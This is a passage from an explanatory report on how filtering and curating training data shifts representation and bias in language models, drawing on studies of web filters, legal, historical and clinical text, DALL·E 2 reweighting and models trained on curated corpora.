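- a doubling of local home values
- a school with four times as many students

Each of these effects is small, but they can add up. One hypothetical school is in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another is in a county that is 60% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. If the schools are otherwise alike, the regression predicts a score about 10 points higher for the first. But it explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location predicts its score poorly.

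Topic affected the score more than location did. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Perhaps students at well-funded schools write more like professional journalists, which would account for part of the link with wealth.

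The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference in scores. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' (r = 0.12). The essay question affected the filter's scores far more, and answers to one about advertising scored especially high. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction. Developers can't rely on this filter to keep out misinformation, because a false story written in the style of a newspaper can easily pass.

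Because many of the articles' writers were minors, Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model on them. Their results therefore concern whose writing gets into a corpus, and can't establish whether a model trained on it would treat rural or poorer people worse.

### Men, women and seven filters

More recent evidence suggests that different types of filter can change a group's share in opposite directions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They identified the people named on the pages and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. They then applied two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters to the mentions of people,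 which averaged about 128,000 per sample.

The word list from C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of each group's mentions, usually with a slightly higher rate for women. The quality filters removed far more, and their effect ran the other way. The one modelled on WebText, GPT-2's collection of Reddit-linked pages, removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. Putting Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts and removal rates into the share formula gives these results:

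| Group | Share before filtering | After C4 word list | After Wikipedia-style filter | After WebText-style filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 66.6% | 66.8% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| Post-colonial men | 11.9% | 12.0% | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Western women | 17.3% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| Post-colonial women | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.7% |

Women's combined share fell from 21.5% to 21.2% with the word list but rose to 24.7% with the WebText-style filter.

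Stranisci and Hardmeier give the rise little prominence. Their abstract reports that filtering makes vulnerable groups more under-represented, and their introduction names women as the group most affected. Women are the most affected group under the word lists and, with one tie, the toxicity classifiers, but not under the quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier reason that quality filters are a poor way to find harmful text, so the loss of men's mentions isn't a side effect of harm reduction. That is fair, but when a developer uses both types of filter, the corpus reflects their combined effect.

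Some of the text that the word lists removed was pornography, which many developers would want to exclude. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor. Other matches look accidental. The five most frequent matches for the C4 list included "Dick", which is also a man's name, and the five for a list of hate-speech terms included "married to".

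The study covers only people mentioned in the text who are notable enough to appear in Wikidata, not the people who wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists sentence by sentence, whereas Google discarded any page containing a listed word, so the C4 pipeline would have lost more mentions than the study measured.

This exercise is hard to repeat for the models people use now. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, for example, did not mention filtering for harmful content. Without access to the filter or the discarded text, outsiders can't calculate a retention rate for any group.

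### An audit of sentences already flagged

Another audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), found much larger gaps between groups, though they are easy to misread. It tested four filters (two word lists and two toxicity classifiers) and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a system is in use. The C4 word list flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences about women more often than those about men, and sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people.

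However, the researchers calculated these rates from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Within that set, the C4 list flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women. The 4.2% from the earlier study is a much better guide to the proportion of women's mentions that the list removes from ordinary web text.

Rates computed only among flagged sentences can rank two groups in the opposite order from rates computed among all sentences. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention group A and another 1,000 mention group B. The filters flag 10 sentences about A, 8 because of the word list, and 100 about B, 50 because of the word list. The word list accounts for 80% of the flagged sentences about A and 50% of those about B, but it removes only 0.8% of all sentences about A and 5% of those about B. The audit shows that sexual vocabulary is a more common reason for flagging when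 a sentence mentions women or transgender people, but it can't show how much more of the text mentioning them the filters remove overall.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students, who were interns on the project, to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, they wanted to keep a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts, which one of the toxicity classifiers had flagged. But the researchers deliberately over-sampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to flagged text in general.

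The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.46. It is defined as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. These figures imply chance agreement of about 72%, since both students usually chose to keep the sentence. Stranisci and colleagues describe the exercise as a first pass and acknowledge that two people can't represent the range of views about harm.

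### Less toxic output, at a cost

Toxicity filters do achieve their main purpose. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of C4 and of the Pile, a collection from 22 sources including books, research papers and web pages. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, so a developer who wants a chatbot that rarely insults anyone has good reason to filter.

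The size of the improvement is less certain, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the models' output. Perspective tends to give higher toxicity scores to sentences that name marginalised groups, so a model that learned to mention those groups less often would seem less toxic, even if what it said about them was no less hostile.

Filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic language, a skill needed to moderate online platforms. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the recognition tasks before testing it, but this did not make up for the missing pages. An inverse filter, which discards the least toxic pages, gave the best results on every recognition test. The strictest toxicity filter also lowered scores on general question-answering by an average of 2.7%, though this may simply be because it removed 39% of the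 training text.

This trade-off counts as relocation only if the weaker models miss abuse of some groups more than others. A moderation system that misses insults to all groups equally is less useful but no more biased. If it mostly misses insults to a few groups, the filter has spared those groups some abuse from the model but exposed them to more from other people. Longpre and colleagues did not break down their results by targeted group.

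Quality filters improved most question-answering scores and the recognition of toxic language, but they also increased toxic output. One possible reason is that toxic pages in these corpora had higher average quality scores than non-toxic ones. Books, for instance, are well edited but contain a lot of swearing and sex. Similarly, Stranisci and Hardmeier's WebText-style filter kept 55% of sentences overall but 69.3% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter.

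This can't be the whole explanation, because Longpre and colleagues found that discarding the highest-quality text also increased toxic output. Still, a developer can't assume that a quality filter will make a model more polite.

### What newer quality classifiers reward

Many recent pipelines try to select pages for their educational value. A large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller classifier learns to imitate the grades so that it can process the whole crawl with little compute. GPT-3's filter rewarded resemblance to a few sources. The newer classifiers target educational value instead, but they are also sensitive to style.

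In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers. The average score from the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose slightly more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages met the usual threshold of 3 only after the rewrite.

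A rewrite can also make a page clearer, so some of the increase may be deserved. But the average score rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers tested, which suggests a general preference for the style. The large model that supplies the grades may be partly responsible. When people graded 100 pages by the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after the rewrite, so the difference is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

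Quality filters don't reliably reproduce their own reference collection, either. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that models trained on a filter's selections can outperform models trained directly on the reference collection, even when that collection is large enough. The filter also doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting the reference text. The paper attributes this to the filter implicitly discarding part of the reference collection too. This fits the ratio of probabilities given earlier, since a Wikipedia article that reads like an ordinary web page will get a middling score. A curator who picks Wikipedia as the example of good writing will therefore get the text that differs most from the rest of the web, which is not quite the same as text like Wikipedia.

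### Training without a quality filter

For very large models, quality filtering may be unnecessary. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2%. Small models did better on filtered text. But models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra pages with their words in random order.

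Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Filtering still takes less computation to produce a capable model.

Mohri and colleagues measured prediction error and performance on standard benchmarks, and did not test for toxicity or bias. Their results weaken the argument that text should be discarded because it makes a model less capable, but have no direct bearing on whether it makes a model more offensive. They cite a 2025 paper in which Kenneth Li and others argue that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in later training. If that is right, developers could keep the toxic pages, preserve the model's ability to recognise abuse, and remove the toxic behaviour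 afterwards.

### Correcting the shares in DALL·E 2

A developer who filters training data can sometimes undo the effect on each group's share of the data. The clearest example comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes how the company prepared the data for its 2022 model that generates images from text. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, and set them to catch nearly all such images even if they also flagged many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless.

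To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost exclusively men. The filters had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in image captions, and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

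OpenAI's solution was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had removed most. Its example is a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, dogs fall to a third of what remains. Counting every remaining dog twice during training brings them back to half. In the share formula, each group gets a weight proportional to 1/r, which cancels its retention rate, r.

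Real images don't come in such neat groups, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. It then gave each image the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rules instead of broad categories, such as pictures of women.

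After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values, and most of the other words OpenAI checked had also moved closer to theirs. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples that had shown bias. Reweighting therefore removed most of the bias that the filters had introduced, at least for the words OpenAI checked, while still keeping the explicit images out. But the unfiltered model also favoured male chief executives, and OpenAI did not try to correct that.

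A similar correction should be possible for text. To offset the effect of the C4 blocklist, a developer would have to weight each remaining page in African American English about 1.6 times as heavily as a page in White-aligned English (0.938 / 0.58). This would only restore the dialect's original share of about 0.11% and couldn't bring back the subjects or expressions that disappeared with the discarded pages.

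For its next image model, OpenAI also changed the filters themselves. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content, partly to reduce the bias against images of women. Without further correction, DALL·E 3 still tended to produce people who looked white, young and female, biases that OpenAI describes as similar to those of DALL·E 2.

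## What edited, professional and historical texts already contain

People who argue for narrowing assume that the chosen text lacks the bias of the web. Researchers have checked this for several kinds of text, including court opinions, children's books, encyclopaedias and medical notes. Such text can contain stereotyped associations, such as often mentioning women near words for home and men near words for work. It can leave people out, as authors or as subjects. It can also record unequal treatment accurately, as a court archive does if judges sentenced one group more harshly. These problems need different remedies. A developer can discard or reword a stereotyped passage, but can fill a gap only by finding more text. Rewriting an accurate record would make it false.

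### How word associations are measured

A corpus can contain a stereotype even if no sentence states it. To detect it, researchers turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software learns the vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, so words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

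Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) built the Word Embedding Association Test on these similarities. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, explain the calculation with the stereotype that links women to home and men to work. Each female or male word w gets a score:

s(w) = average similarity of w to home words − average similarity of w to work words

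The effect size compares the two groups of words:

d = (average s of female words − average s of male words) / standard deviation of s over all these words

Suppose "she" and "her" score 0.20 and 0.10, while "he" and "him" score −0.05 and −0.15. The group averages are 0.15 and −0.10, a difference of 0.25. Dividing that by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.13, gives a d of about 1.9. The maximum is 2, and 0.5 counts as a medium effect. To see whether chance could explain a result, researchers shuffle the words between the two groups many times and recalculate d each time.

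Because of the division, d measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate, not how far apart their scores are. If all four scores above were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.9, so it isn't directly comparable to a percentage such as women's share of a profession.

### Court opinions compared with the web

Judges write formally and seldom insult anyone. *Pile of Law* (2022), which presents a 256-gigabyte legal dataset, gives reasons to think that recent legal text contains no openly derogatory expressions about vulnerable groups. But Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019) found racial associations in the opinions of US state and federal appeal courts. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, then examined about ten times as many opinions, more than 12 million, the oldest from 1650. They began with the word lists that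 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had used on Common Crawl:

| Association | d on the web | d in court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Men with career, women with family | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The link between men and careers is almost as strong in the opinions as on the web. The racial association is more than a third weaker, but so is the harmless one about flowers, which served as a check. Judges may write little about flowers, or the difference may arise because two different algorithms produced the vectors. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that court opinions contain racial bias, but only weak evidence that they contain less of it than the web.

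General word lists can also miss what matters in a specialist corpus. Matthews and colleagues added lists of favourable legal words, unfavourable ones such as "meritless", and words for granting and denying motions. Opinions mostly refer to people by surname, so the team used surnames that the US census links overwhelmingly to one racial group. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were closer than European ones to pleasant words, but also closer to unfavourable legal words. Words for women were slightly more pleasant than words for men (d = 0.20), yet more closely associated with denial (d = 0.46). A developer who ran only the standard test might conclude that the corpus favoured both groups. The legal lists are also rough, since they count "affirmed" as a grant even though a court that affirms a conviction rules against the defendant who appealed.

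Matthews and colleagues tested whether leaving out the oldest opinions, which date from times of open legal discrimination, would reduce bias. They trained new vectors on seven collections that began at dates from 1865 to 2000 and all ended in 2020. Black and Hispanic surnames had moderate to large negative associations in every collection. Excluding older opinions slightly reduced the effect for favourable and unfavourable words and hardly changed it for grants and denials.

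All seven collections include opinions from the last two decades, so they can't show how biased the older opinions are by themselves. *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions* (Jinturkar, 2023) compares periods more directly, using over 6 million cases from 1860 to 2009. Black names were closer to unpleasant words in nearly every period and region, and there was no evidence that the bias was stronger before 1950 than after.

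### Books, films and conversations

Charlesworth and colleagues applied the association test to seven collections of English totalling more than 65 million words. The collections covered young children's speech, their parents' speech to them, adults' telephone calls, and books and screen transcripts for each age group. They tested whether the text linked women with home, arts, reading and good things, and men with work, science, maths and bad things.

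The average effect size was 0.57. It was 0.46 in text aimed at children and 0.66 in text by or for adults, but the difference between age groups was not significant. The effect size was 0.61 even in the speech of the children, whose average age was about three. Not all of these associations favour men, since women were linked with good things. The Association for Psychological Science describes another study in which the wording of young children's books linked boys with maths and girls with reading.

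Publishers' editing made no obvious difference. Children's books scored 0.76 and adult books 0.67, both above parents' speech (0.44) and below telephone calls (1.02). Film and television had the lowest scores, at 0.27 for children and 0.32 for adults, but they are also more recent than most of the books, which date from before 1923. Charlesworth and colleagues found a small decline over time that just missed statistical significance, and they couldn't separate the effect of a text's period from that of its format.

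Other evidence suggests that associations in edited text change, though not always for the better. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) tracks them through a historical collection of American English. "Hysterical" was among the five words most strongly linked with women in 1920 but was no longer in the top 100 by 1990. "Emotional" became much more strongly linked with women over the twentieth century.

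### Text that is free to use because it is old

Copyright pushes many curators towards old text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied Common Corpus, then the largest public-domain dataset for training language models. Limiting the dataset to public-domain texts favours older ones in practice, and most of its text comes from the 18th and 19th centuries.

The team had Meta's model Llama 3.1 grade 2 million passages from books and newspapers in nine languages. Each passage got separate scores from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. Violence was the most common problem. For each kind of bias, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0, and no more than 3% of passages in any dataset got the top score.

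These rates seem low for text that old, but the grading instructions set a high bar, and the team had only 15 human-graded passages to check them against. No web text was graded the same way, so the figures can't show which source is worse. A passage can also assume, without disparaging anyone, that women stay at home.

Filters built for the web work poorly on this material, and scanning errors add to the problem. A toxicity classifier that Arnett and colleagues tried tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters, and was too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". Blocklists treat one word as an insult to women, but in one set of old newspapers it always meant a female dog or another animal.

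The team therefore trained its own classifier and set a rule based on the sum of the five scores. The rule leaves a passage alone if the total is 3 or less and no single score exceeds 2. A score of 2 means the text clearly expresses biased beliefs about a group, so a passage that openly disparages one race, but has no other fault, enters the corpus unchanged. Llama adds a content warning to passages above these limits and rewrites the worst ones. Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds to preserve the historical character of the texts and because they had little public-domain text to spare. A developer who wants more recent attitudes and a clear legal position has to license newer text, as the GPT-NL project did with Dutch news publishers.

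### Experts and crowds

A curator who wants to reduce political bias might choose text written by experts over text written by volunteers. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics from *Encyclopædia Britannica* and Wikipedia, all collected on 8 June 2012. They looked for 1,000 phrases that indicate a party's viewpoint, such as "death tax" instead of "estate tax". An article's slant is negative if it leans Democratic and positive if it leans Republican. Its bias is the size of the slant in either direction, so opposite slants don't cancel out. Pairing articles on the same topic let them compare the two sources without deciding what a neutral article would say.

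Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic. Wikipedia leaned further and had more bias per article, but its articles were also longer, averaging 4,113 words against Britannica's 1,778. The extra length left more room for partisan phrases, which appeared in 73% of Wikipedia's articles and 34% of Britannica's. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased. The per-word figure seems more relevant to a training corpus, because a model learns from tokens rather than articles. On this evidence, a developer who replaced Wikipedia with Britannica would gain little or no political neutrality.

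Revision did reduce bias in Wikipedia articles. Heavily revised articles had about as little bias as their Britannica counterparts, but the average article, with 1,924 revisions, had not been revised enough to match them. Doubling an article's length added about twice as much bias as doubling its revisions removed. The method detects only partisan vocabulary, so it would miss an article that argued for one side in neutral words. Both encyclopaedias may also have changed since 2012.

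### Clinical notes

Clinical notes are an obvious source of text for a medical model, and trained professionals write them, though nobody edits them for publication. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes from one American medical centre for words that professional guidelines discourage, such as "noncompliant" and "drug seeking", and found them in 2.5% of notes. With other patient and clinician characteristics held constant, the rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, a relative increase of about 27%. Among patients with diabetes, the difference was 2.1 points. Differences between individual clinicians explained almost none of the variation, so a curator couldn't solve the problem by excluding notes by a few clinicians.

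In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify whole sentences in notes on 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the north-eastern US. The table gives the share of patients whose notes contained each kind of language at least once. "Status" means signs of power or privilege, such as a partner's job at a prominent company.

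| Patient group | Any stigmatising language | Any positive language | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 54.9% | 64.9% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 49.7% | 57.6% | 7.1% |
| White | 46.7% | 58.6% | 13.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 45.4% | 58.3% | 9.4% |

The odds of stigmatising language were 22% higher for Black patients than for white patients after adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and language, and 16% higher after further adjustment for details of the birth. Positive language was also more common for Black patients, so part of the difference may arise because clinicians wrote more about them. For Hispanic patients, the clearest difference was in mentions of status, which were just over half as common as for white patients. The hospitals' records lacked race or ethnicity for 45% of patients, so Hulchafo and colleagues estimated it from names and neighbourhoods.

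The two studies' overall rates differ widely, partly because Hulchafo and colleagues counted patients, who had 11 notes each on average, and partly because they used a broader definition. Their examples of stigmatising language include "Complained of itching on palms/soles", which many readers would consider neutral. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found such language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. The 2.5% from Himmelstein and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with their word counts, in which "abuse" alone appears 5,768 times. The differences between patient groups are probably more informative than any overall rate.

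A hospital that wants to filter out this language can't rely on a ready-made tool. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained a classifier on notes about births in New York. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on similar notes but below 0.70 on notes from several specialties at a Boston hospital. One reason is that a word with a purely clinical meaning in one specialty can express a judgement in another.

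### People missing from the text

The association test needs a word to appear often enough to have a reliable vector, so it works worst for the groups that appear least in a corpus, and it would show no bias against a group that the corpus never mentioned. Matthews and colleagues wanted 200 surnames for each racial group, each found in at least 300 opinions. For Native Americans and Alaskans they found only 46, even after lowering the minimum to 30 opinions, because fewer tribal courts publish their opinions or supply them to the database.

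Gaps in who wrote the texts are just as easy to miss. Women account for 12.3% of historical appointments to the federal bench, according to figures cited by Matthews and colleagues, so even a complete and accurate archive of federal opinions would consist mostly of men's writing. Greenstein and Zhu point out that Wikipedia covers knowledge traditionally associated with women in less depth, a gap that counting partisan phrases can't detect.

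### Accurate records of unequal treatment

Some of the most troubling content in professional text is true. *Does Jamal Receive a Harsher Sentence Than James* examines prison sentences, controlling for criminal record and many other factors. Inmates whose first names were one standard deviation more stereotypically Black than average received sentences 409 days longer than inmates whose names were one standard deviation less stereotypically Black than average. A database could record every prison sentence correctly and still contain this disparity, so fact-checking would not remove it.

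Deleting such records also has drawbacks. *Pile of Law* leaves its court opinions unfiltered, partly because a legal model must be able to interpret cases such as *Brown*, on segregated schools, and *Loving*, on interracial marriage. Those opinions have to describe the unjust laws they struck down.

The association test can't distinguish a record of events from a stereotype. In the version that Charlesworth and colleagues used, the "bad" words include "murder", "abuse" and "killer", which criminal courts use routinely. If prosecutors charge one group more often, its names will tend to appear nearer to such words even if every judge writes neutrally. In clinical notes, a single sentence can contain both a record and a judgement. "Refused" and "declined" may describe the same event accurately, but "refused" suggests a difficult patient.

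### When an association mirrors the world

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan noted that an association may only reflect the world. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares associations in Twitter posts from each US state and 99 countries with statistics on gaps between men's and women's opportunities and status. Some of the associations correlate with those gaps.

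As with the nurse pronouns, whether such an association counts as a bias depends on the reference standard. The choice of standard matters most when a system is used to assess individuals rather than describe groups, since a male applicant for a nursing job shouldn't be ranked lower because most nurses are women.

It is less clear what a link between Black names and unpleasant words would reflect. In court opinions, it might reflect who appears in criminal cases, but that depends partly on whom the police and prosecutors chose to pursue. A text may also be out of date. An 1880 newspaper could accurately report who worked in offices then, but a model trained on it would be wrong about who works in them now.

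Text may also help maintain the differences it describes. Charlesworth and colleagues give the example of a parent who says "daddy is still at the office". The sentence may be true, but a child who hears many like it may learn that offices are for men. The researchers leave open how much language reflects such roles and how much it perpetuates them. Their effect sizes also can't show whether a text exaggerates a real difference. To find out, a developer would have to compare, for example, the share of women among nurses in the corpus with their share among nurses in the workforce.

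## Models trained from the start on a curated corpus

A filtered crawl is still web text, so training on one doesn't show what happens when a developer excludes web text altogether. A better test is to train two models the same way, one on curated text and one on web text, and compare them. Pretraining is expensive, so researchers usually do this with models far smaller than the ones people use.

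### Nine models and three corpora

A team at M42, a health company in Abu Dhabi, ran a fairly thorough comparison of this kind in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*. More than 99% of the team's healthcare corpus, HC4, comes from research papers and their abstracts, and about 0.03% comes from clinical guidelines. The sources include no patient records, so the stigmatising language that other researchers found in clinical notes probably had little influence.

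The team trained three model architectures (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) on each of three corpora (HC4, FineWeb and SlimPajama), which gave nine models. FineWeb and SlimPajama consist largely of filtered web text, and the team cut both to 89 billion tokens to match HC4. The models have between 124 million and 179 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

The first test measured tone. The team asked each model to complete the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about real people, such as "Jacob Zachar is an American actor whose". A classifier labelled each completion positive, neutral or negative, and the team compared the proportion of each label with that in the original sentences. The HC4 models' tone did not differ significantly from Wikipedia's for men or women. On prompts about ethnic groups, they were generally more neutral than Wikipedia, most clearly for European Americans,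 while the FineWeb models tended to be more positive about every group.

This is a good result for the curated corpus, but the comparison is with Wikipedia, whose tone varies between groups. The classifier labelled 4.4% of Wikipedia's sentences about men negative, compared with 2.9% of those about women and 12.6% of those about Hispanic and Latino Americans. A model that shows no shift reproduces such differences. The neutral tone may also come from the genre, since research papers seldom praise or insult anyone.

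### How the opioid test works

The second test concerned pain relief. The team took medical exam questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the sentence mentioning the pain, and added "She was prescribed" or "He was prescribed". It then had GPT-4o write versions that named the patient's ethnic group and a neutral version that did not. This gave 72 cases for each of seven groups. The team built similar sets for age and gender.

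For each drug m and group g, the team compared how likely the model was to name the drug in the two versions:

R(m, g) = median over all cases of P(m | prompt naming g) / P(m | neutral prompt)

A drug counts as over-prescribed for a group if R is above 1 and the difference is statistically significant, and as under-prescribed if R is below 1 and the difference is significant. Testing nine opioids for seven groups means 63 comparisons, so the team divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 63. The Net Bias Prescription Score is then

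NBPS = number of over-prescribed drugs − number of under-prescribed drugs

With nine opioids, the score runs from −9 to +9. The size of each change doesn't affect it, so if naming a group consistently raises the probability of oxycodone from 1% to 1.1%, that adds one point, the same as a rise from 1% to 3%. Opposite changes cancel out: the GPT-2 model trained on SlimPajama scored 0 for Hispanic patients because four opioids became more likely and four less likely.

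### What the nine models did

The table gives the opioid scores, calculated from the team's counts, for two of the seven ethnic groups and two of the four age groups.

| Corpus and architecture | American Indian or Alaska Native | White | Children | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC4, GPT-2 | −3 | +4 | +5 | −2 |
| HC4, Llama-3 | +9 | +3 | +5 | −4 |
| HC4, Mistral | +6 | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| SlimPajama, GPT-2 | −1 | −7 | +1 | +3 |
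| SlimPajama, Llama-3 | +6 | −3 | +2 | 0 |
| SlimPajama, Mistral | −5 | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| FineWeb, GPT-2 | −9 | −7 | +1 | +4 |
| FineWeb, Llama-3 | +8 | +6 | −4 | 0 |
| FineWeb, Mistral | −3 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The HC4 models had the strongest tendency to over-prescribe when a prompt named an ethnic group. For the Llama-3 model trained on HC4, naming a group made an opioid significantly more likely in 46 of the 63 comparisons, compared with 34 for the FineWeb version and 18 for the SlimPajama version. The HC4 models also under-prescribed less often than the others, and the Llama-3 version did so in only one of the 63 comparisons.

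Architecture mattered about as much as the corpus. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, all three Llama-3 models scored well above zero and all three GPT-2 models scored below it. The team did not determine why. Training each model several times from different random starting points would help show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The age results are more consistent. All three HC4 models under-prescribed opioids to elderly patients, and none of the six web-trained models did. The HC4 models also leaned further towards prescribing opioids to children than any of the web-trained models.

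When opioid prompts named a patient's ethnicity, the HC4 models departed from their neutral-prompt answers less often overall than the FineWeb models did, but more of their departures were towards over-prescription. They also under-prescribed to elderly patients, which the web-trained models did not. Together with the more neutral tone, this looks more like relocation of bias than removal. However, the neutral prompt is a poor stand-in for correct care. A score of zero means that naming the group changed nothing, which is a reasonable goal for ethnicity in most of these cases, but a doctor should consider age before prescribing an opioid. The extra opioids for children are harder to defend than the low scores for elderly patients, which could reflect either sensible caution or neglect of their pain. The test can't distinguish the two.

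Another way to judge bias by ethnicity is whether the model treats the groups alike, regardless of how it responds to the neutral prompt. By that standard, the Llama-3 model trained on HC4 did better than its FineWeb counterpart. Its scores ranged from +3 to +9 across the seven groups, while the FineWeb model's ranged from −5 for Asian patients to +8 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. With Mistral, the FineWeb model had the narrower range.

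Models this small have learned which words tend to occur together but not much medicine, so none of these scores should be treated as medical judgements. Given the case of a man with worsening chest pain and nausea, the Llama-3 model trained on HC4 wrote that he was prescribed an antibiotic. Research papers may name an ethnic group mainly when they study a health problem in that group, which would tie the group's name to drugs more closely than ordinary writing does, though the team did not test this explanation. The team also suspects that larger models would be somewhat less sensitive to demographic details, but it lacked the resources to check.

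### Textbooks written by machines

A developer who doesn't trust existing text can have a model write new text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft did this for phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The researchers chose 20,000 topics and had existing language models produce about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on science, daily life and other general knowledge. Another 7 billion tokens came from the training data of an earlier coding model. Of those, 6 billion were filtered code, the only text in the mix that a model had not written.

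The web still had some influence. The prompts for the textbooks included samples of web text to add variety, and the models that wrote the textbooks had been trained on web text.

To test for toxicity, Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts designed to provoke offensive answers and graded the results by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34 prompts, against 54 for Meta's Llama 2 and 50 for Falcon, both trained mainly on web text and about five times as large. The larger models also misunderstood more of the prompts. When misunderstood prompts are excluded, phi-1.5 failed 42% of the time and the other two 74% and 72%, so its advantage doesn't come only from understanding the questions better.

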